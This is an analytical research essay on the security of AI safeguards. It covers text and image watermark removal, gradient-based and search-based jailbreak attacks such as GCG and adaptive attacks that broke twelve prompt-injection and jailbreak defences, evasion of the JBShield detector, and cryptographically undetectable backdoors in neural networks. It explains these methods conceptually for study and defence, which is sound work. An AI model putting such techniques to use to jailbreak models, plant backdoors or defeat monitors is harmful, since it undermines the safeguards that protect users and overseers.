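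*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) presents the main challenge. It tested three text watermarks against seven ways of changing the text, from swapping single words to paraphrasing whole documents. The attacks removed the mark from 26% of the texts on average. Human reviewers compared a sample of these texts with the originals and judged that about 60% had become worse. Counting only removals that preserved quality, the success rate was about 10%.

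These averages include methods that rarely worked, and a real attacker would choose the most effective. After human review, the best success rates were 18%, 23% and 49% for the three watermarks. These estimates each rest on at most 20 reviewed texts, but they suggest that removing a watermark without damaging the text was still difficult for this kind of attack.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested both assumptions. The best automatic judge scored only 77% on a measure of agreement with human reviewers, and its errors can build up over hundreds of changes. This is a serious practical objection, although better judges would weaken it. To test whether the walk forgets its starting point, the researchers gave language models an altered text and two possible originals. In 4,555 tests, with up to 1,000 changes per text, the models always identified the correct original.

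So the walk had not reached the state the proof requires, but an attacker may not need it to. A story can lose its excess of green tokens and still keep its plot and characters. In the same experiments, changing one sentence at a time removed one of the watermarks from 75% of the texts, even though all the altered texts remained traceable.

A similar reply applies to their suggestion that good texts may form separate islands. They point out that a series of small edits is unlikely to turn *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* without producing some bad stories on the way. But the attacker can stay on the *Star Wars* island if it contains enough unmarked versions of that story.

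The argument matters most when the attacker only has access to models weaker than the marked one. An attacker with an equally good unmarked model can use it to generate the answer, so there is no mark to remove.

### Watermarks in use

Several large companies have adopted watermarks or related labels, according to Cao and colleagues. Google's SynthID adds an invisible mark as a model generates content, and Meta uses both visible and invisible marks. OpenAI supports C2PA, a standard for attaching information about a file's origin. That information is separate from the pixels, so someone can remove it without changing the picture. China requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and the EU's AI Act calls for machine-readable marks. The United States has relied more on executive orders, official guidelines and voluntary standards.

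SynthID isn't among the watermarks named in the experiments above, so their success rates don't directly show how easily an attacker could remove it. A removable watermark can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues suggest using weak watermarks to keep AI-generated text out of training data, make cheating on assignments less convenient and trace exact copies. None of these uses requires the watermark to withstand a determined attacker.

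## Searching for inputs that defeat trained refusal

Trained refusal has no key, so an attacker can use any prompt that gets a harmful request answered, and nobody knows how many such prompts exist. In tests published in October 2025, successful automated searches typically needed between 13 and 110 tries to get past a language model's defences.

### A large space with an unknown number of working inputs

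Many automated attacks add a suffix to an unchanged request. The suffix is a short string of tokens that doesn't have to make sense. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^20 possible 20-token suffixes, about 10^90 or 2^299. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang et al., 2026) puts the number above 10^100 for a version of Llama 3, which has a larger vocabulary.

Du and colleagues treat the number of possible suffixes as a problem for the defender, who has to recognise harmful suffixes that can look like anything. A lock designer would present such a number as a strength. But as with locks, how many guesses an attacker needs depends on the share of suffixes that work, and the size of the space doesn't determine that share.

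Unlike a key, a prompt that works once may fail the next time, because chatbots generate their words partly at random. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that sends many randomly altered versions of a request until one gets a harmful answer. When the researchers sent successful prompts again, only about 30% of the new replies were harmful for text and 15% for audio.

With more tries, the average success rate over many requests rises more and more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. Earlier work described this rise as a power law, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that it doesn't follow one cleanly. An evaluator who measures success over a hundred tries and extrapolates to a thousand could therefore make a large error.

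### How gradients narrow the choices

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the method that a winning team later adapted for the Trojan Detection Challenge. It looks for the suffix s that solves

min over s in {1, …, V}^k of L(s) = −log p(y | q, s)

Here q is the harmful request, k is the length of the suffix and V is the size of the vocabulary. The target y is a short opening that agrees to the request, and p is the probability that the model begins its reply with y. Zou and colleagues target only the opening because a model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to answer. Many different answers would satisfy the attacker, so requiring one exact answer would make the search harder for no benefit.

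Changing one token in a 20-token suffix gives about 640,000 alternatives. A gradient gives a rough estimate of the loss for all of them at once, which GCG uses only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on a sample from that list and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) gives the published budget as 500 steps with 512 queries each. The total is 256,000 evaluations, or about 2^18, in a space of 2^299 possible suffixes.

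On a small open model, GCG produced the exact harmful target text in 88 of 100 cases. AutoPrompt, which makes a similar shortlist but fixes in advance which position to change, succeeded in 25. The relaxation methods PEZ and GBDA never succeeded. All four methods had gradients, so the large differences came from how they used them. Testing real tokens seems to have been essential.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) reports that gradient-guided suffixes work much better than random ones. However, its random baseline used only one suffix per request, with no search. The comparison rules out the idea that any odd string works, but it doesn't show how a random search with the same budget would perform.

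An attacker doesn't always need gradients from the target. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and tried them on the commercial models of 2023, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. The GPT rates may be high partly because one of the open models was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other text that a model reads for someone else. The attacker's problem is similar in both cases because any text that changes the model's behaviour will work.

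The table shows the results of attacks designed for each defence. Where Nasr and colleagues tried several underlying models, it gives the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 99% | Search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 95% | Search |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction | 98% / 96% | Reinforcement learning / gradients |
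| Circuit Breakers | Trains on known attacks | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | Trains on known attacks | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains on known attacks | 96% | Search |
| Protect AI Detector | Separate filter | 90% | Search |
| PromptGuard | Separate filter | 94% | Search |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% | Search |
| Model Armor | Separate filter | 90% | Search |
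| Data Sentinel | Tests the input with a secret | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares actions | 89% | Search |

Earlier tests had made these defences look much stronger. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for attackers, and Data Sentinel had reported missing almost no attacks. Standard attack prompts had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The search's success rate also depended on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, it ranged from 47% to 81%, depending on the defence.

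In the search attack, a language model rewrites promising texts from earlier rounds, and the attacker tests the new versions on the target. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model also proposes texts, but the attacker trains it on the results. Both attacks need a measure of progress. Nasr and colleagues point out that scoring attempts only as pass or fail would turn the search into random guessing, so they had another model grade each attempt from 1 to 10.

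Two of the defences rely on a secret that the attackers never had to guess. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a hidden phrase and treats the input as hostile if the model fails. Attackers found inputs that changed the model's task but still let it repeat the phrase. MELON hides the prompt it uses for its second run. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time on a Llama model, and those who knew its design succeeded 95% of the time.

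Nasr and colleagues don't break down their successes by type of attack, and a fair breakdown would be difficult because they picked the attacks they expected to work best on each defence. They used gradients on one defence, reinforcement learning on four, and both search and human attackers on eight. More than 500 people competed in the human attack contest for $20,000 in prizes.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, and the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario, while the search had a single run of 800 tries. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

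The search attack took a median of 13 to 110 tries, depending on the combination of model and defence, excluding runs that never succeeded. These figures don't count the computing needed to write each suggestion, so comparing them directly with GCG's 256,000 evaluations would be misleading. The search probably needs so few tries because a language model proposes plausible sentences, which are far more likely than random tokens to influence another model.

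### What this means for the smoothness explanation

Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences without gradients, so a loss landscape too rough for gradient-based attacks may not protect a model. On RPO, the only defence on which they tried both methods, reinforcement learning beat gradients by two percentage points, too small a difference to show that either method is better.

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Attacks succeed even though the search landscape isn't very smooth. They need enough working inputs to exist, a good source of inputs to try, and some way to recognise which failed attempts are promising.

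Because of that last requirement, a weaker version of the smoothness explanation could still be true. A grade from 1 to 10 is useful only if texts similar to a high-scoring one are more likely to work than texts chosen at random. Against Data Sentinel, scores stayed low until the attacker found a few texts that partly worked, then rose quickly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a similar case in which government testers' automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, one that works across many requests.

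A defender can make it harder for attackers to tell whether their search is making progress, or reduce the number of inputs that work. Hiding progress may stop one kind of search, but the working inputs remain available to anyone who finds them another way. Some designs remove working inputs, such as systems that plan their actions before reading any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their evaluation because injected text could not have changed the plan in most of their scenarios. Such systems suit only a limited range of tasks.

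### TrapSuffix and the misleading slope

TrapSuffix makes the attacker's loss misleading on purpose, whereas gradient masking is often an accident. Du and colleagues choose 100 trap suffixes made of tokens that are rare in ordinary text, then fine-tune the model using a small adapter. For a random suffix S and a copy S′ that contains a trap, one part of the training loss is

max(0, L(S′) − L(S) + γ)

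L is the attacker's loss and γ is a margin. This term in the training loss reaches zero only when the trap looks better to the attacker by at least γ. Other terms steer the gradient towards traps and discourage harmful answers to them. The model also learns to answer traps without its usual refusal phrases, so an attacker who watches for those phrases to disappear will stop too soon. With the AutoDAN attack, 96% to 100% of the apparent successes were false.

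Du and colleagues tested five suffix attacks on three open models, with 100 harmful questions each. They report that average success fell from 53% to 1%. (Their abstract says "below 0.01%", which appears to confuse a fraction with a percentage.) But they count an attack as defeated if its suffix contains a trap token, even when the model gives a harmful answer, because the defender can then trace it. The attacks produced 124 harmful answers in 1,500 attempts, and 109 of those answers were traceable. If traceable attacks count as successes, since the attacker still gets the answer, the success rate is about 8%, which is still a large improvement.

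Suffixes that Du and colleagues had optimised on the original models all failed on the defended versions, so some working inputs did disappear. But ordinary fine-tuning might also break such fragile strings, and the researchers report no comparison with a model fine-tuned without traps. In a test on 25 questions, GCG succeeded 16% of the time on the undefended model and never on the defended one. It still never succeeded when the researchers removed any two of the four trap-related parts from the training loss, so the misleading slope may not be what stopped the attack.

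The adaptive tests were also limited to GCG on one model. An attacker who knew every trap and avoided them all still failed on all 25 questions, but that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%. Raising the limit to 4,000 steps didn't help the attacker. Du and colleagues exclude attacks that work through the meaning of a prompt, the kind that succeeded often for Nasr and colleagues. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of TrapSuffix against such attacks.

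### Breaking and rebuilding JBShield

JBShield is a detector that uses a model's internal values to score each request on how toxic it seems and how much it resembles a jailbreak. It raises an alarm only if both scores are high. Its designers had reported a 0% success rate for attackers in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) added the toxicity score to the attacker's loss, and the search pushed that score below the threshold while the other stayed high. In the attack's best result, 53% of the suffixes found for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model produced a harmful answer without an alarm. That was 47 of 100 requests, because the search didn't find a suffix for every request.

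Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It relies on earlier work that found a direction in a model's internal values associated with refusing. RTV measures how closely those values align with this direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a list of 15 numbers, f(x). It then calculates how unusual the list is:

d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

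The mean μ and covariance Σ describe a reference group of prompts, so d measures distance from that group while allowing for its normal variation. RTV uses one group of harmless prompts and one of plainly harmful prompts, and flags anything far from both. RTV can let plainly harmful requests through because the model should refuse them anyway.

With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, RTV caught all 164 prompts designed to beat JBShield. At 1% false alarms, it caught 81% of them. Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works, and succeeded on 7% of requests after 13 times as many steps. Most runs reached the limit of 600 steps, but the successful ones took 181 on average, so a higher limit might not have helped much.

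They argue that the attacker faces a conflict, because turning off refusal moves the internal values away from those of a harmless prompt. If that were always true, RTV would block nearly every working input. But the formulas don't clearly support it. Harmless prompts have a positive alignment in their measurements, and the attack's loss as printed also rewards positive alignment.

Results on fluent prompts are stronger evidence against a general conflict. RTV caught only 58% of 50 jailbreaks from PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes natural-sounding prompts. JBShield caught 77%, though it needs examples of attacks to calibrate and RTV doesn't. RTV removes the inputs it flags regardless of how the attacker found them, but it misses many fluent ones. Derya and Sunar tested RTV on only one model, and their adaptive attacks all used gradients.

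### Separate classifiers

Large developers no longer rely on trained refusal alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes layers that include the model's own alignment, safeguards that block content, and monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers static jailbreak tests and tests over several turns of conversation. A static test can't adapt to the defence, a weakness Nasr and colleagues found in many earlier evaluations.

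Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate models, to check the inputs and outputs of its chatbot Claude. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. An attacker who keeps drawing from the same stock of prompts would therefore succeed about 20 times less often, which is equivalent to a little over four bits of security. People who attacked the system for a reward found one universal jailbreak.

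A classifier that checks the model's answer can block harmful content whatever prompt produced it, so it can stop a jailbreak from working without recognising the prompt. The attacker then has to disguise the answer as well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes how attackers could get around the first version of the system by scattering harmful information through a longer text or by getting the model to write in a disguised form. Both methods tended to make the model less capable. The first version also required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. The new version adds much less computation and refuses fewer harmless requests, and testers found no universal jailbreak that consistently drew detailed answers to all the target questions.

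In independent tests in July 2026, the research group FAR.AI measured what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking. All four models accept an enormous number of possible prompts, so the size of the search space can't explain the difference.

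Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For help with chemical weapons, its November 2026 figures are 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have even odds of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. In practice, some requests are much harder than others, and a company that monitors for repeated attempts may close the account before then.

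## When a large key space does protect: signatures and pseudorandom codes

A backdoor that activates only on a valid digital signature can withstand the trigger searches described so far, because a signature with one wrong bit fails in the same way as random noise. The proofs depend on certain mathematical problems being hard. They cover attempts to find a working signature, but not attempts to delete the check, blur the input or train a replacement model. Watermarks are harder to protect because they also have to tolerate errors.

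### A check with no near misses

In a digital signature scheme, the signer uses a secret signing key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone can check that signature with a public verification key. Cryptographers design these schemes so that nobody without the signing key can produce a valid signature for a new message, even if they have the verification key and have seen valid signatures on many other messages.

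To someone guessing, a signature check behaves like the pass-fail lock described earlier. It is more secure when the attacker has the model's files, because it stores only the verification key, which can't be used to create signatures. The lock may store the correct key to compare guesses against, and the attacker can then read it.

A signature scheme must also resist every efficient attack, whereas parities can still be learned with linear algebra despite the gradient-variance theorem. Even so, the number of possible signatures overstates the scheme's security. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, has 512-bit signatures, but its designers aimed for about 128 bits of security because an attacker can exploit the mathematical relationship between the public and private keys instead of guessing signatures.

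### A backdoor that needs a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model. It then sells customers small changes to their applications, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that guarantee approval.

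The first version of the backdoor uses a checksum. The company divides the input values into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group, which sets whether the number of non-negative values in that group must be odd or even. The backdoor opens if every group meets its condition. The company can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one value per group. An ordinary input passes with probability 2^-n, and n might be 2,048, so trying inputs at random would be hopeless. But anyone who opens the file can read the secret bits, and someone who knows the groups can work out all the bits from a single doctored application.

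The second version replaces the checksum with a signature. The input now has three parts: w is most of the application, y is one bit giving the answer the attacker wants, and σ is the space for a signature. If h is the original model, the backdoored model computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

With an n-bit signature, the company changes at most n + 1 bits of the input, so the input needs n + 1 bits that can change without anyone noticing.

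Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this backdoor is black-box undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm limited to queries can distinguish the backdoored model from the original with more than a negligible advantage. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the security parameter, which here sets the signature length. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any such power.

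The proof shows by reduction that anyone who broke the design could also break the signature scheme. Suppose a program could tell the two models apart. They give identical answers except on inputs that contain a valid signature, so the program must query such an input. A forger could then build the backdoored model from the public verification key, run the program on it and find the valid signature among the program's queries. Telling the models apart by querying them is therefore infeasible if forging signatures is infeasible.

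Reading the weights doesn't help anyone find a trigger either. A defender might notice the signature check in the network, but would still have to forge a signature to pass it. So a search like Neural Cleanse would not find this trigger, however well the defender chose the loss.

The backdoor is also non-replicable: seeing doctored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Each signature covers the rest of the application, so one customer's signature fails on another customer's form. To prove non-replicability, Goldwasser and colleagues consider someone who learns from doctored inputs and then produces a new input that fools the model. That person could have made the examples alone, by generating a fresh pair of keys and putting the new verification key in the model. The new input can't contain a new valid signature, because that would be a forgery, so it must exploit a weakness unrelated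 to the backdoor.

Such weaknesses are common, since most image classifiers have adversarial examples. Non-replicability guarantees only that seeing doctored inputs doesn't make the model any easier to fool.

### Hiding the check from someone with the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues do not disguise the signature check inside the network. But they describe another backdoor that is white-box undetectable, meaning that even a defender with all the weights and training data can't tell it is there. It works for a restricted kind of network with one hidden layer, in which each unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)) for an input x. The weights g and the shift b are random and fixed, and training only adjusts how the units are combined.

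The company chooses the random weights so that, for a secret vector k, g·k is almost exactly half of an odd number in every unit. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by half a cycle plus a whole number of cycles. Every unit changes sign, which reverses the model's answer. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary random ones would mean solving continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. But anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, and then use the backdoor themselves.

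*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) achieves both properties at once for a much wider range of networks. The method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program's code while preserving what it does. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart. The attacker converts a trained network into a circuit of logic gates, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. An honest developer would do the same without adding the backdoor.

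Obfuscation alone isn't enough to hide the backdoor, because a circuit with a backdoor doesn't behave identically to one without. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore require the input to contain a secret seed as well as a valid signature. To check the seed, the circuit uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch it into a string twice as long, then compares the result with a stored string.

No efficient observer can tell whether the stored string was generated from a seed or chosen at random. If the seed has 128 bits, at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings can come from a seed, so a random string is almost certainly not one of them. With such a string, no input could pass the check, and the circuit would behave exactly like the clean model. Obfuscation makes that circuit and the clean model look alike, so the circuit with the real backdoor also looks clean.

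The attacker could hide the seed in a language model's prompt, for instance as a pattern of deliberate typos that encodes one bit per word. This version leaves out the signature, so it has no guarantee against copying.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The threat also depends on honest developers routinely obfuscating their models. If few of them did, a cautious buyer could refuse obfuscated models.

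### Signature checks used for protection

The plain signature check is practical to build. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) runs one alongside ordinary image classifiers. The attacker hides a message and its signature in the lowest bits of a picture's pixel values, where nobody would see them. A separate program extracts the signature, verifies it and changes the classifier's answer. The attack cut accuracy from 92% to 0.8% on photographs in ten classes, and from 80% to 1% on those in 1,000 classes.

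Extracting the signature was slow. With Dilithium2, a scheme intended to resist quantum computers, each signature is about 19,000 bits long, too many for the smaller photographs. On larger photographs, running the smallest classifier with the backdoor took up to 26 times as long as running it without.

Ngo and colleagues also used the check in three ways to protect a model:

- As a watermark, it makes the model give 100 pictures false labels chosen by the owner, but only to an auditor who has the owner's signatures. The auditor got all 100 labels. Without valid signatures, the match was 14% for the ten-class model and zero for the other.
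- As a login, it scrambles the answers for anyone without a valid key. Accuracy with a wrong key was 10% on ten classes and 0.1% on 1,000.
- To trace leaks, it gives each of 100 customers' copies a different set of false labels. Every copy matched its own set perfectly and matched no other customer's set more than 23% of the time.

These results were almost guaranteed because ordinary program code makes the decision and the network doesn't have to learn anything. The table compares the three backdoor designs.

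| Design | Works on | Hidden from someone with the weights | Copying from examples | Main assumption | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any model | Not necessarily | Doesn't work | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Working code beside image classifiers |
| Specially chosen random weights | Networks with one layer of fixed random weights | Yes | Easy | Certain lattice problems are hard | A proof |
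| Obfuscated check | Any network, if developers routinely obfuscate | Yes | Doesn't work on classifiers | As for the signature check, plus secure obfuscation | A proof |

### Getting by without the signature

Someone with the files can try to remove the check. Ngo and colleagues prove that no change to the classifier's weights can remove their watermark, but only because the check is separate from the classifier and the proof assumes it stays in place. The thief they describe, who steals the model with malware, could delete the check and keep a classifier that works perfectly. They acknowledge that all their schemes require attackers to have only black-box access. LLA, the lock for language models, is harder to bypass this way because the published network is incomplete without the key.

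The login scheme may fail even under black-box access. When the key is wrong, the scheme swaps the top class's score with that of another class, chosen by a keyed hash of part of the picture, and leaves the other scores unchanged. If the service returned all the scores, an attacker could send a picture, then send it again with a tiny change that altered the hash. The two replies would normally differ in the scores of three classes: the apparent winner in each reply and the true class.

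In the loan example, the bank wants to remove the check. It might find an undisguised check by inspecting the network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that obfuscation could also make a backdoor harder to remove without ruining the model, but they don't prove it.

Fine-tuning the model probably won't remove the signature check. On any input without a valid signature, the check outputs zero, and small changes to its weights don't alter that. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, so gradient descent doesn't change them.

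Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to any network made of on-off units. They run three copies of the network and take a majority vote. Changing one weight can alter at most one copy's answer, so the vote stays the same and the gradient is zero. This protects the network only from gradient descent. A defender could change many weights at once, or treat the on-off steps as smooth when calculating the gradient, as researchers did with the staircase function. A customer would also notice that fine-tuning the network had no effect. The plain signature backdoor avoids this problem because the rest of the network still trains normally.

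Distillation should remove a signature backdoor completely. The bank would train a new network on the old one's answers to ordinary applications, none of which contain a valid signature. Those answers match the clean model's, so the new network couldn't learn the backdoor from them. The same reasoning applies to the watermark, which Ngo and colleagues concede doesn't survive distillation.

A defender can also damage the signature before it reaches the model. Every bit has to be right, so rounding the loan amount or slightly blurring a picture could be enough. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a general version of this defence, which averages the model's outputs over many copies of the input with random noise added. For outputs between −1 and 1, noise with standard deviation σ and an averaged output s(x), they prove that

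|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs x and x′. This holds for every model, however maliciously someone built it, and the defender never has to find the backdoor. To guarantee that a trigger moves the averaged output by no more than 0.25, σ has to be about 15 times the length of the change the trigger makes. That much noise may spoil the model's normal answers.

An attacker who knows σ can respond by making a larger change to the input, or by storing the signature in an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that the original survives some damage. Kalavasis and colleagues expect that noise or a spelling corrector would stop their attacks, but that modified attacks could get around those defences.

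### Watermarks from pseudorandom codes

A watermark has to survive small changes to a picture or text, so its detector can't reject a mark for one wrong bit. Pseudorandom error-correcting codes, which Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024, are meant to combine this tolerance with secrecy. A string from such a code looks random to anyone without the secret key, but the key's owner can still recognise it after some bits have changed. In a picture, the string sets the signs of the starting noise, as described earlier.

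The only practical version works in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Its secret key is a list P of r parity checks, each of which names t of the n positions in a string. The public key consists of a random mask z and a matrix G, chosen so that any sum of its columns passes every check. The encoder picks a random string s and some sparse random noise e, and outputs

x = G·s + e + z

The decoder adds z again, which cancels the mask, and then adds up the bits at the positions named in each check. Without noise, every sum would be 0. If each bit has probability ω of being wrong, a check passes with probability

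(1 + (1 − 2ω)^t)/2

An unrelated string passes each check with probability one half. The decoder reports a mark if the share of checks that pass is at least 1/2 + r^(−1/4).

Someone who has only G faces the noisy parity problem discussed earlier, where linear algebra failed. The proof of secrecy assumes that this problem is hard and that G doesn't reveal the checks in P.

Increasing t, the number of positions in each check, gives an attacker more possible checks to search, but it also makes checks fail more often, because a single wrong bit spoils a check. In marked pictures with 7.4% of the bits wrong, checks pass about 81% of the time when t is 3, 66% when t is 7, and only 55% when t is 14. For a string of 2^17 bits, the decoder needs just over 55% of checks to pass, so t can't go above 14 at that noise level.

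### Attacks on the codes

*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) calculated how much security these codes provide at realistic sizes. The image scheme's stated security level was the base-2 logarithm of its nominal key space, the number of possible checks. For strings of 2^14 bits, that gives 39 bits of security when t is 3 and 86 when t is 7.

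The first attack finds some of the secret checks with the same meet-in-the-middle method that breaks double DES. A check on t positions corresponds to t rows of G that sum to zero. The attacker divides the rows into two halves, stores the sums of about t/2 rows from one half, and looks for matching sums from the other. A few checks are enough to detect the watermark if the attacker has several pictures made with the same key.

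The attack takes fewer than 2^46 operations against the image scheme for every t from 3 to 7. That many operations would take about 20 hours at a billion a second. In tests on Stable Diffusion with t = 3, the attack recovered an average of about six of the more than 15,000 checks, which was enough to detect 93% of the marks with no false alarms.

The second attack exploits a shortcut in the key-generation software, which builds most rows of G by adding t − 1 rows from a small starting set. For a string of 2^17 bits and t = 3, there are only about 859,000 possible sums for 130,000 rows, so some rows are bound to be identical. The positions corresponding to identical rows then agree more often than they would by chance in every marked string. Wang and colleagues give a slower way to generate keys that makes such repeats very unlikely.

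Their third attack removes the mark. The attacker works out which bits the encoder's noise flipped, then flips only other bits. If the encoder flipped 20% of the bits and an attacker flipped a random 20%, some flips would cancel and 32% of the bits would end up wrong. An attacker who knows the noise can make 40% wrong, which may be more than the decoder can tolerate.

This attack limits the language-model scheme to at most 75 bits of security at any setting with strings of up to 2^17 bits, even though there are about 2^202 possible checks when t = 14. Performing 2^75 operations would still keep a million machines busy for over a year at a billion operations a second each. The attack on the image scheme takes fewer than 2^60 operations. Once Wang and colleagues knew the noise, they used gradient steps to find small changes to 100 pictures with t = 3. These changes removed 67% of the marks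 when each colour value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255, and 96% when the limit was 16.

All three attacks start from the public key. A company that both added and checked its own marks could keep G and z secret, and the attacks wouldn't work in their current form. Wang and colleagues study the public-key version because it lets many companies add marks that only a regulator can detect.

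Longer strings would help, but 128 bits of security would require strings of more than 2^24 bits. Wang and colleagues estimate that a language model's output could hold at most about 2^20 bits, and an image generator's starting noise at most 2^16.

The language-model scheme also has a more basic problem, because its mark needs a lot of randomness in the choice of words. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the owner's own detector couldn't find the mark at normal settings. With enough randomness for the detector to find 60% of the marks, the text began to mix languages.

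### Separating secrecy from error correction

In *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes*, most of the same team later proposed a code that avoids the conflict over t (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They first protect the message with an ordinary error-correcting code, then add a mask computed from a secret key and a nonce, a random number chosen anew for each picture. The marked string also carries the nonce, with its own protection against errors.

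The owner recovers the nonce, computes the same mask and removes it by adding it again. One wrong bit in the picture remains one wrong bit after the mask is removed, so the error-correcting code works as usual. That code no longer has to look random, because the mask provides all the secrecy. The designers can therefore choose the best code for correcting errors and still use a 256-bit key.

Wang and colleagues also point out a much simpler flaw in T2SMark, a rival image watermark. It encrypts each message with a session key and the session key with a master key, but both keys have only 16 bits, so an attacker can try all 65,536 values of either key almost instantly. Wang and colleagues estimate that reading the hidden messages in T2SMark, the pseudorandom-code watermark or Gaussian Shading takes fewer than 2^28 operations. The estimate for the pseudorandom code is lower than their earlier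 46-bit limit, probably because that limit also covered stronger settings.

The 256-bit figure for the new scheme applies only to reading the message, which might contain a user's identity or the time of creation. It also depends on never reusing a nonce. With 64-bit nonces, a service that made around five billion pictures under one key would have about an even chance of repeating one. Two pictures with the same nonce would have the same mask, which would reveal how their encoded messages differ. Changing the key from time to time would prevent this.

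Wang and colleagues report better detection than all three competing methods under each of the 56 kinds of image change they tested. But their definition of robustness assumes that errors occur at random, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which bits to change. Someone who removes a mark by regenerating the picture doesn't need to read the message.

### Proofs about removal

A proof can cover deliberate removal if it limits how much the attacker may change. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave such a proof for the secret rotation they proposed, assuming that the attacker could see marked pictures but not use the detector. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) shows that the defence fails without that assumption. An attacker can send the detector a batch of prepared queries and work out the rotation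 from the answers. The same rotation protects every picture, so the attacker has to do this only once.

Access to detectors is becoming common. According to Lee and Chang, Google already lets the public check pictures for its SynthID watermark and has announced a service for automated queries. Anthropic has announced one for its text watermarks.

Their new scheme uses a fresh rotation for each picture, which it computes from a nonce. A long-term secret transformation hides the nonce from attackers but lets the detector recover it. If the attacker can change the starting noise by an amount σ, they prove that

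Pr[an attack of size σ removes the mark] − Pr[random noise of size √2·σ removes the mark]

is at most negligible, for any efficient attacker who can send batches of queries. They also show that no smaller factor than √2 would do. The factor may arise because the fresh rotation acts on half of the values, and an attacker who concentrates the whole change on half of the values can make each of those changes √2 times as large.

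The guarantee is relative to random noise, so if noise of that size would remove the mark, an attacker may be able to remove it too. The guarantee is also consistent with the argument by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues that no watermark can be strong, because their attacker can make any change that preserves a picture's quality. Regeneration could therefore exceed the limit σ. Lee and Chang report that their mark withstood the regeneration attacks they tried, but this is an experimental result, not part of the proof.

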